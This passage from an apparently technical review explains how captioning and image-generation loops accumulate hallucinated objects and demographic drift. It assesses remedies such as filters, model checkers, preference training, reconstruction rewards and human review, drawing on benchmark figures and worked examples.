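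The people in the new pictures were younger for every emotion and most activities. In pictures of dancing and music, the share of younger people rose from 33% to 86%. For the emotions, there were also more women. The table covers three categories from PHASE, a set of everyday scenes. The first two columns follow from the paper's counts. The last applies the formula above, with $f$ and $o$ estimated from those shares and from the paper's measure of agreement between the labels before and after the pass:

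| Category | Women in the photographs | Women after one pass | Women in the long run, if the rates stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 50% | 77% | 83% |
| Anger | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| Sports | 9% | 20% | 27% |

The relay did not simply exaggerate the majority, as sharpened decoding does. Most of the angry people in the photographs were men, and most of those in the new pictures were women. The estimates suggest that happiness and anger were both moving towards a default of roughly 85% women from very different starting points. (The estimate for anger is uncertain, because only 35 of the angry people in the photographs were women.)

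The relay's default for sports is mostly male. By the same estimates, 44% of the women in sports photographs became men, while only 16% of the men became women. Dogan and colleagues find it interesting that the share of women still rose, against the usual stereotype, but this was because nearly all the original athletes were men.

The captions were not false. The vast majority used neutral words such as "person", and the captioner was instructed to concentrate on the emotion or activity. But the generator had to draw a specific person, and it often drew a young woman. A second captioner could then write "a young woman is laughing", which would be true of the generated image but not of the man in the original photograph. The first caption's omission would have become a false detail even though neither captioner invented anything. The same could happen with cutlery if a caption mentions only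 "a table set for dinner" and the generator adds a fork by default.

Some of the measured drift may come from the labelling. People labelled the photographs, but a version of LLaVA labelled the generated pictures, so any tendency of the model to label faces as younger or more feminine would look like drift. The evidence on repeated rounds is also limited. Dogan and colleagues ran five rounds only in a small test that began with text, where the pictures again showed mostly young women. They considered one pass enough for the main runs because successive pictures in their trials were very similar. But small changes in the same direction can add up, and the estimates above do not rule out a large further shift in anger.

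A single pass of description and redrawing also changed how accurately LLaVA-NeXT recognized what people were doing or feeling. For sports, its accuracy rose from 70% on the photographs to 82% on the generated images, perhaps because the generator drew more typical scenes. For happy faces in RAF-DB, a collection of close-up portraits, its accuracy fell from 84% to 53%.

### Telephone games

Zhao, Li and colleagues used relays to find out which objects survive together. They asked for pictures of two things side by side, ran five rounds, and repeated this three times for each pair. They then calculated how often a language model found both things in the descriptions:

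$$F(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of descriptions with both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{number of repetitions} \times \text{number of rounds}}.$$

A pair that appears in 12 of the 15 descriptions scores 0.8. With GPT-4o as the captioner and DALL-E 3 as the generator, 246 of 400 pairs scored below 1, so at least one description of each of those pairs lacked one of the two things. This standard is strict, but even a single object disappeared or changed within five rounds in 26.4% of cases. The score treats a cow that vanishes the same as a cow that becomes a pig, so it isn't a hallucination rate.

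The team repeated the test with systems from StepFun and Alibaba. The scores for the 400 pairs correlated between systems at about 0.5, so pairs that broke up in one system tended to break up in the others. Neither how similar the two words were nor how similar the two objects looked predicted which pairs would break up. Shared biases in the training data are a likely reason, although some pairs may be hard to draw together. In either case, using captions and pictures from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

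When Zhao, Li and colleagues asked image models for an object on a television screen, the models failed to produce the combination in 74% of cases. Adding an intermediate idea such as "cartoon style" to the prompt reduced this to 43%, presumably because the training data included many cartoons on screens. Models may also fail to produce unusual but true combinations, such as chopsticks beside a dinner plate, because these are rare in the training data.

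*The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to unified models, which both caption and generate images, and measures how far the meaning drifts. A unified model could be especially prone to drawn-in errors, because the same association between plates and forks might affect both its captions and its images. But it might also be better at recognizing what is in the images it generated.

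Drift is much easier to limit when the loop keeps returning to a real photograph. In *Learning How to Ask* (Diesendruck, Lin et al., 2024), GPT-4V captioned a photograph and DALL-E 3 redrew it from the caption. GPT-4V then compared the new picture with the original and suggested corrections to the caption. In the paper's examples, the pictures stayed close to the photograph, in one case for 20 cycles. When the loop started from the words "a happy day" instead, the pictures changed from a wedding photo shoot to a walk in a garden, though all of them still fitted the words. A short text leaves most of the picture open, so the generator can keep adding details without contradicting it.

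Even with the photograph available, the captions didn't clearly become more accurate. After four cycles, GPT-4 could answer 65.2% of questions about 200 everyday photographs from the captions alone, up from 63.2% with ordinary GPT-4V captions. An automatic score for how well the captions' statements matched the images fell slightly, from 0.699 to 0.682. The cycles may have added false details along with useful ones.

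### Separating drift from learning

No model was trained during the experiment by Hintze and colleagues, so repeating it a year later with the same models would have given about the same results, however many of the pictures had spread across the web. News reports have nonetheless presented relays as evidence about training. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), for example, describes the experiment as pointing to answers about what happens when AI starts training on its own output.

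A relay can show which errors a captioner and a generator are likely to put into training data. In the simple model, it gives an idea of $f$ and $o$ for the current pair, but not of how training would change them. Training a captioner on pictures with drawn forks might make it better at recognizing forks, which would lower $f$, or might lead it to associate tables with forks more strongly, which would raise $f$.

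Relays would be a useful control in a training experiment. Researchers could start two chains from the same photographs of forkless tables, one with frozen models and one in which the captioner is retrained each round. Forks would probably accumulate in both. If they accumulated faster in the chain with retraining, and its captioner also mentioned more forks in a separate set of real photographs without any, that would show that training had strengthened the association. Hu and colleagues came closest to this design, but even when they froze one of the two models, the other was still learning.

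## Filtering, checking and mixing in human captions

Developers can reduce the errors in a training loop by training the captioner to make fewer new mistakes, removing false statements before the next model trains on the captions, or adding information that doesn't come from a captioner, such as human-written text. In the simple recursion described earlier, better captioner training lowers $a$, the errors that each captioner adds, removing false statements lowers $b$, the share of errors it inherits, and outside information can lower either.

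With $a$ = 5% and $b$ = 0.5, the error rate settled at 10%. If a filter removed 80% of the false mentions in every round, the captioner's raw output would settle at about 5.6% and the filtered captions at about 1.2%. But the filter is usually a model too, and may have learned the same false associations as the captioner.

### BLIP's captioner and filter

*BLIP* (2022) describes an early filtering method called CapFilt. The team fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained model on human-written COCO captions. One copy became a captioner and the other a filter that judged whether a text matched an image. The captioner wrote a new caption for each web image, and the filter removed any original web text or new caption that it judged not to match. The team then trained a new model on the remaining image-text pairs and the human-captioned images.

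With 14 million images, this raised the new model's CIDEr score on COCO, which measures overlap with human captions, from 127.8 to 129.7. Using only the captioner or only the filter helped less, and training for longer on the original texts didn't help. The team did not count hallucinations.

The BLIP team also tested whether the captioner and filter needed to be separate. When they fine-tuned the two separately, the filter rejected 25% of captions. When the two shared most of their parameters, it rejected only 8%, and the final model was slightly worse, with a CIDEr score of 129.0. They attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that the filter tended to accept the captioner's mistakes. Both results fit that explanation, though the team didn't report how many of the accepted captions were false.

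Much of the benefit may have come from the human captions. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) tried a similar method without them, with a captioner trained on filtered web text and with CLIP as the filter. This worked only slightly better than training on the filtered web text alone.

### When the checker shares the captioner's bias

Suppose a set of captions contains 1,000 object mentions, of which 100 are false. A checker that removes 80 of the false mentions and no true ones leaves 20 among 920, or 2.2%. If it removes only 20, then 80 remain among 980, or 8.2%. In general, a checker that catches a share $c$ of the false mentions lowers an error rate of $h$ to

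$$\frac{h(1-c)}{1-hc}.$$

A checker with the captioner's bias also misses the more harmful errors. Suppose 25 of the 100 false mentions are random slips and 75 are systematic, such as mentions of forks on laid tables that have none. If the checker makes the same systematic mistakes, it might remove 20 of the slips and none of the systematic errors. The error rate falls to 8.2%, but the systematic share of errors rises from 75% to 94%. As described earlier, the next captioner learns systematic errors most reliably.

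The checker's quality can determine whether an error grows. If each captioner multiplies the share of captions that mention a nonexistent fork by 1.5, the checker must delete at least a third of those mentions in each round to stop the growth. If it deletes 80%, the error almost disappears within a few rounds. If it deletes 20%, the share still grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, from 10% to 25% in five rounds.

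Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *HalDec-Bench*, measured how well VLMs detect the errors of real captioners. People labelled about 104,000 sentences as correct or incorrect, and each VLM scored single sentences against the image. The table gives the chance that a correct sentence received a higher score than an incorrect one by the same captioner, so guessing would give 50%:

| Checker | ShareGPT4V's captions | GPT-4o's captions | Llama-4's captions | Gemini-3-Pro's captions |
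|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 73.6% | 66.1% | 66.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% (own) | 63.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama-4 (smaller version) | 80.8% | 67.8% | 59.9% (own) | 56.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 83.0% | 54.2% (own) |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 78.4% | 60.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama-4 were better than Qwen2.5 at checking ShareGPT4V's captions, but each was worse than Qwen2.5 at checking its own captions. This is good evidence that captioners and checkers make correlated errors. Gemini-3-Pro's result is less clear, because none of the 21 checkers scored above 62.2% on its captions. Better captioners make fewer errors, but the errors that remain tend to be subtle.

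Part of the problem may be that false sentences sound plausible. When Saito and colleagues paired sentences with randomly chosen images, Llama-4 gave the hallucinated sentences a higher probability than the correct ones. A checker with similar language biases could accept a false caption such as "a fork lies beside the plate" for the same reason the captioner wrote it.

Old filters are not a way around this. On average, the BLIP model in the benchmark scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

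Filtering can still help if the developer discards a lot of sentences. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences that Llama-4 scored highest, the error rate among sentences from GPT-4o's captions fell to 5.0%. But the highest-scoring sentences may also be the most generic. Checkers gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct, even though the checkers had no information about each sentence's position.

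### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

A model's claims about an image depend on how it is prompted. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* breaks a model's caption into single facts and checks each one by asking the same model a yes/no question. LLaVA-1.5 sometimes mentioned a potted plant in its caption but answered "no" when asked whether there was one. In a hand check, 94% of its "no" answers and 97% of its "yes" answers about objects were right.

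We can't tell from these figures what share of the false objects it caught, because that depends on how often it answered no. If it answered no for one object in ten, it would have caught about 78% of them, close to the good checker in the example above. This is a rough estimate, because the hand check covered only 100 questions per model across three types. Answers about attributes and relations were less reliable, with 74% to 82% correct.

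Training on preferences derived from these self-checks lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, from 36.4% to 10.3%. So a captioner can correct many of its own errors, probably those caused by long captions drifting away from the image. The method can't correct an error if the model also answers yes to the short question, as it would if its image encoder confused knives with forks.

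Checking captions with several models helps somewhat. In *HalDec-Bench*, averaging the scores of Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini raised the detection score on ShareGPT4V's captions to 86.0%, from 81.5% for the better of the two alone. But on Llama-4's own captions, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher alone (73.0%) than when averaged with Llama-4 (72.3%).

Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, had several fine-tuned VLMs vote on which parts of a text were hallucinated. The models tended to disagree where human annotators also disagreed. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that a person should check a caption, though it can't reveal an error that all the models make.

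### A biased filter over many rounds

A filter can also make an error more common. Suppose a captioner calls a certain kind of gray tablecloth gray 90% of the time and blue 10% of the time. The filter tends to make the same mistake, so it accepts every "blue" caption but only half of the "gray" ones. This doubles the odds of "blue" in the filtered captions, from 1:9 to 2:9. If each new captioner exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, the filter doubles the odds again in every round, and after five rounds 78% of the filtered captions say "blue".

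Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a related result for a model that fits a line, or its equivalent with many inputs. In each round, the model labels new examples, a checker discards labels too far from its own estimate, and the next model trains on the rest. If $\theta_k$ stands for the model's parameters after $k$ rounds and $\theta_c$ for the checker's estimate of them, then

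$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{sampling noise},$$

where $\rho$ is below 1. The first term shrinks with every round, and the noise also disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at the checker's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. A stricter checker only gets it there faster.

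Early rounds can still improve results, because filtering removes random errors before the checker's bias dominates. A developer who stopped after two or three good rounds might never notice the bias.

Yi and colleagues also tested a small handwritten-digit generator trained on only 500 real images. With a checker trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's pictures improved over 40 rounds until they were almost as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker checkers, the pictures stopped improving sooner or even got worse. The generator gained what the checker had learned from the additional real images, so a checker built from the captioner itself would add much less.

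### Training a captioner to prefer accurate captions

Preference training changes the captioner itself so that it makes fewer new errors. Zhang and colleagues used it to create their 100 million low-hallucination captions. They fine-tuned their captioner on 43,408 human-reviewed captions, then had it write eight captions for each of 300,000 images.

A critic made of two 72-billion-parameter models compared the eight captions. One model split each caption into visual details, and the other judged whether each detail was hallucinated. The best and worst captions for an image formed a training pair. Longer captions contain more errors, so the team balanced the lengths to keep the captioner from simply learning to write less. This left 218,000 pairs.

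For a better caption $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ of the same image $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the captioner gives to a caption, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the better caption relative to the worse one. If the main difference is a false "fork", that word becomes less likely.

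The gains levelled off as the number of pairs grew. The team then replaced the frozen copy with the improved captioner, had it write new captions, and trained it on another 139,000 pairs.

The share of captions free of hallucination rose from 48.33% for the original Qwen2-VL-7B to 77.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute 29.53 percentage points to preference training and a further 3.4 to the second set of pairs, but the 29.53 points already account for the whole rise, so the 3.4 are probably part of them. They do not report this share after the first fine-tuning stage.

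The final rate may also be too high, because GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the training captions and then judged the new captioner's captions. GPT-4o was poor at detecting its own errors in *HalDec-Bench*, and the new captioner may have learned some that the reviewers missed.

Preference training also depends on differences among the eight captions. If the captioner mentions a false fork 60% of the time, about 98% of images will have some captions with the error and some without it. If it mentions one 99% of the time, only about 8% of images will, so the critic has few chances to correct an error that the captioner makes almost every time.

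To test the effect on later models, Zhang and colleagues trained the same VLM on 20 million captions from each of four sources:

| Training captions | Hallucination-free output | Hallucination-free output after light fine-tuning | Average score on 15 tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 68.4% | 39.3% | 57.5 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 33.8% | 43.6% | 58.0 |
| Original Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.1% | 66.2% | 62.7 |
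| Low-hallucination captions | 73.9% | 71.9% | 63.4 |

The last two rows are the best comparison. Training on the improved captioner's output made the next model's captions hallucination-free about six to nine percentage points more often. The two captioners differed by about 30 points on other images, so only part of the improvement seems to have carried over, as in the earlier cleaning experiments. The general scores hardly changed.

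Caption length probably explains the result for alt text. A model trained on short web texts writes short captions, which leave little room for error, and then learns to write longer ones during fine-tuning.

### Rewarding captions that recreate the picture

Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, avoid a critic that reads captions. Their captioner writes eight captions for a real photograph, and a frozen image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, draws a picture from each. The reward $R_i$ for a caption is the similarity between its picture and the photograph, measured by a program called DreamSim. Training makes a caption more likely if its reward is above the average for its group:

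$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}.$$

This is also a way of using outside information, because the comparison always returns to the original photograph, as in DoraCycle.

All four captioners improved after one training run on about 83,000 COCO photographs. On MMHal, where answers to questions about 96 images are scored from 0 to 6 for accuracy and lack of hallucination, Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 3.85 to 4.02. Its captions also covered 79.3% of the objects in a separate set of images, up from 77.9%. Training took 270 to 430 GPU-hours per captioner, much of it presumably spent generating images.

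But training may not discourage the captioner's errors if the generator has the same bias. Suppose a photograph shows a laid table without a fork, and half the captions mention one. If the generator draws only what the caption mentions, the false fork makes its picture slightly less like the photograph, so training discourages the error. If the generator puts a fork beside every plate whatever the caption says, the false captions do no worse than the accurate ones, and training doesn't discourage them.

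The reward could even favor the false captions. The word "fork" might lead the generator to draw a more formal table, with glasses and a tablecloth like those in the original image, and that overall resemblance could outweigh one small extra object.

A slightly higher score would be enough, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. If the four captions with a fork score 0.61 and the four without score 0.60, their values of $A$ are +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 0.9 and 0.3. In practice, other differences between the pictures would partly hide such a small effect, but it could still add up over thousands of similar tables.

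Krestenitis and colleagues did not test this possibility. They did find that a reward based on the wrong kind of similarity can make hallucination worse. For Qwen2-VL-2B, DreamSim raised the MMHal score from 3.63 to 3.71, while LPIPS, which focuses on visual structure, lowered it to 3.49. Replacing Stable Diffusion 3 with another generator gave similar results, although the two generators may share some biases. A direct test would be to count false objects in the captions before and after training, with a separate count for objects that the generator tends to draw unasked.

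### Computing answers with programs

Consistency checks are also unreliable when a VLM trains on questions it writes itself. Heakl and colleagues found that 24% of labels were wrong when chosen by majority vote, and 18% were wrong when the model judged the answers instead. A hallucinated answer can pass the vote if the model repeats it often enough, and it can pass the second check if the model rates it as correct.

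Their own method first has the VLM turn the image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their attributes and positions. A fixed program writes a question from the record and computes the answer, for example by counting the listed mugs. The VLM then checks each fact behind the answer separately. Another filter drops questions that the model can usually answer without seeing the image.

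This reduced the share of wrong answers to about 6%. The method kept only 76% of the questions, compared with 92% for majority voting, but it discarded very few with correct answers. Out of every 100 questions, it kept about 72 with correct answers and 4 with wrong ones, while majority voting kept about 70 with correct answers and 22 with wrong ones.

The program can't correct a wrong record. If the VLM lists a fork that isn't there, the program will answer "yes" to "Are there any forks?" based on that record. The fact check may repeat the mistake because it uses the same VLM. The filter for guessable questions offers some protection, since a model that associates forks with laid tables would often answer "yes" without the image.

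To test for shared blind spots, Heakl and colleagues changed a number or label in 247 claims, and the checker rejected 244 of them. But these weren't mistakes the model tends to make, so the result is weak evidence that the blind spots aren't shared.

The checker also accepted 94.4% of the unaltered claims from the VLM's records. In a separate hand check, only 87.6% of such claims were correct, even after the team had trained the VLM to write better records. If the two samples are comparable, the checker accepted more than half of the false claims. Heakl and colleagues found that checkers' agreement depended more on their size than on their family, so a small model from another developer isn't necessarily a good independent checker.

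Claims about whether an object is present seem to be the safest. Of the claims that the checker accepted, at least two of four other models rejected 26.7% of those about arrows in diagrams but none of those about whether an object was present. This is reassuring unless the checker and the other four models all make the same mistakes about objects.

### Alt text, object detectors and people

Human alt text is cheap, and leaving it out lowered VILA²'s POPE score. But alt text rarely corrects a specific hallucination, because people rarely mention what an image doesn't show, such as the absence of a fork in a picture of dinner. It also contains errors and, increasingly, machine-written text.

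When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o add information from an image's title, they told it to include a name only if the image supported it. This reduces the risk of copying a false title, but it makes the caption depend on the VLM's judgment again.

An object detector can catch a fork that the captioner invented. Developers train detectors on boxes that people drew around objects, and a detector doesn't take the caption as input, so a plausible sentence is less likely to affect its result. However, it may miss a thin fork that is in the image, and a filter would then remove a true statement. Saito and colleagues also note that detectors can only detect the kinds of object they cover. For many of the captioners they tested, the most common errors were in attributes such as color, which a check for objects would miss.

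People are the most independent source, but they are slow. Cheng and colleagues measured 142 seconds per judgment. At that rate, reviewing Zhang and colleagues' 43,408 captions would take about 1,700 hours, and reviewing all 100 million would take almost four million hours. People also make mistakes, as the errors in POPE's answer key showed. *HalDec-Bench* let annotators mark a sentence as "unknown", for example when an object was too small to recognize, and reviewers then checked their work.

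Human labels are more useful if developers use them to train a checker. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) asked models to find an error in a caption, explain it and locate the evidence in the image. Even strong commercial models struggled, but training on human annotations consistently improved performance. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of the captions that every checker accepted, because these will include the errors that all the checkers missed.

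Unlike checking, adding human captions to the training data, as He and colleagues did with real medical reports, dilutes a false association without removing it.

### How many rounds the tests covered

| Remedy | Rounds tested | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP's filter | 1 | Captioner |
| Low-hallucination captions | 2 rounds of preference pairs, then 1 new model | Captioner, then a VLM |
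| CycleCap | 1 | Captioner |
| Program-checked answers | 3 | VLM that answers questions |
| Original alt text kept beside new captions | 4 (compared with leaving it out in only 1) | VLM that also writes the captions |
| Real reports mixed in | 4 | Text-only medical model |
| Frozen captioner or image generator | 10 | The other model in the loop |
| Filtering by an imperfect checker | 15 to 60 | Models of numbers, digits and news summaries |

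The longest tests of filtering didn't involve captioners. In one, Heakl and colleagues put VLMs through three rounds of training with checks by a program, and the smallest model's average gain on ten benchmarks grew from 3.18 to 3.84 points. They did not track false objects in captions.

The best multi-round evidence on false objects comes from the preference training described earlier, in which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less after three rounds. That experiment repeatedly improved one model rather than training a succession of new models on its captions. None of these experiments compared an independent checker with one built from the captioner over several generations of captioners.
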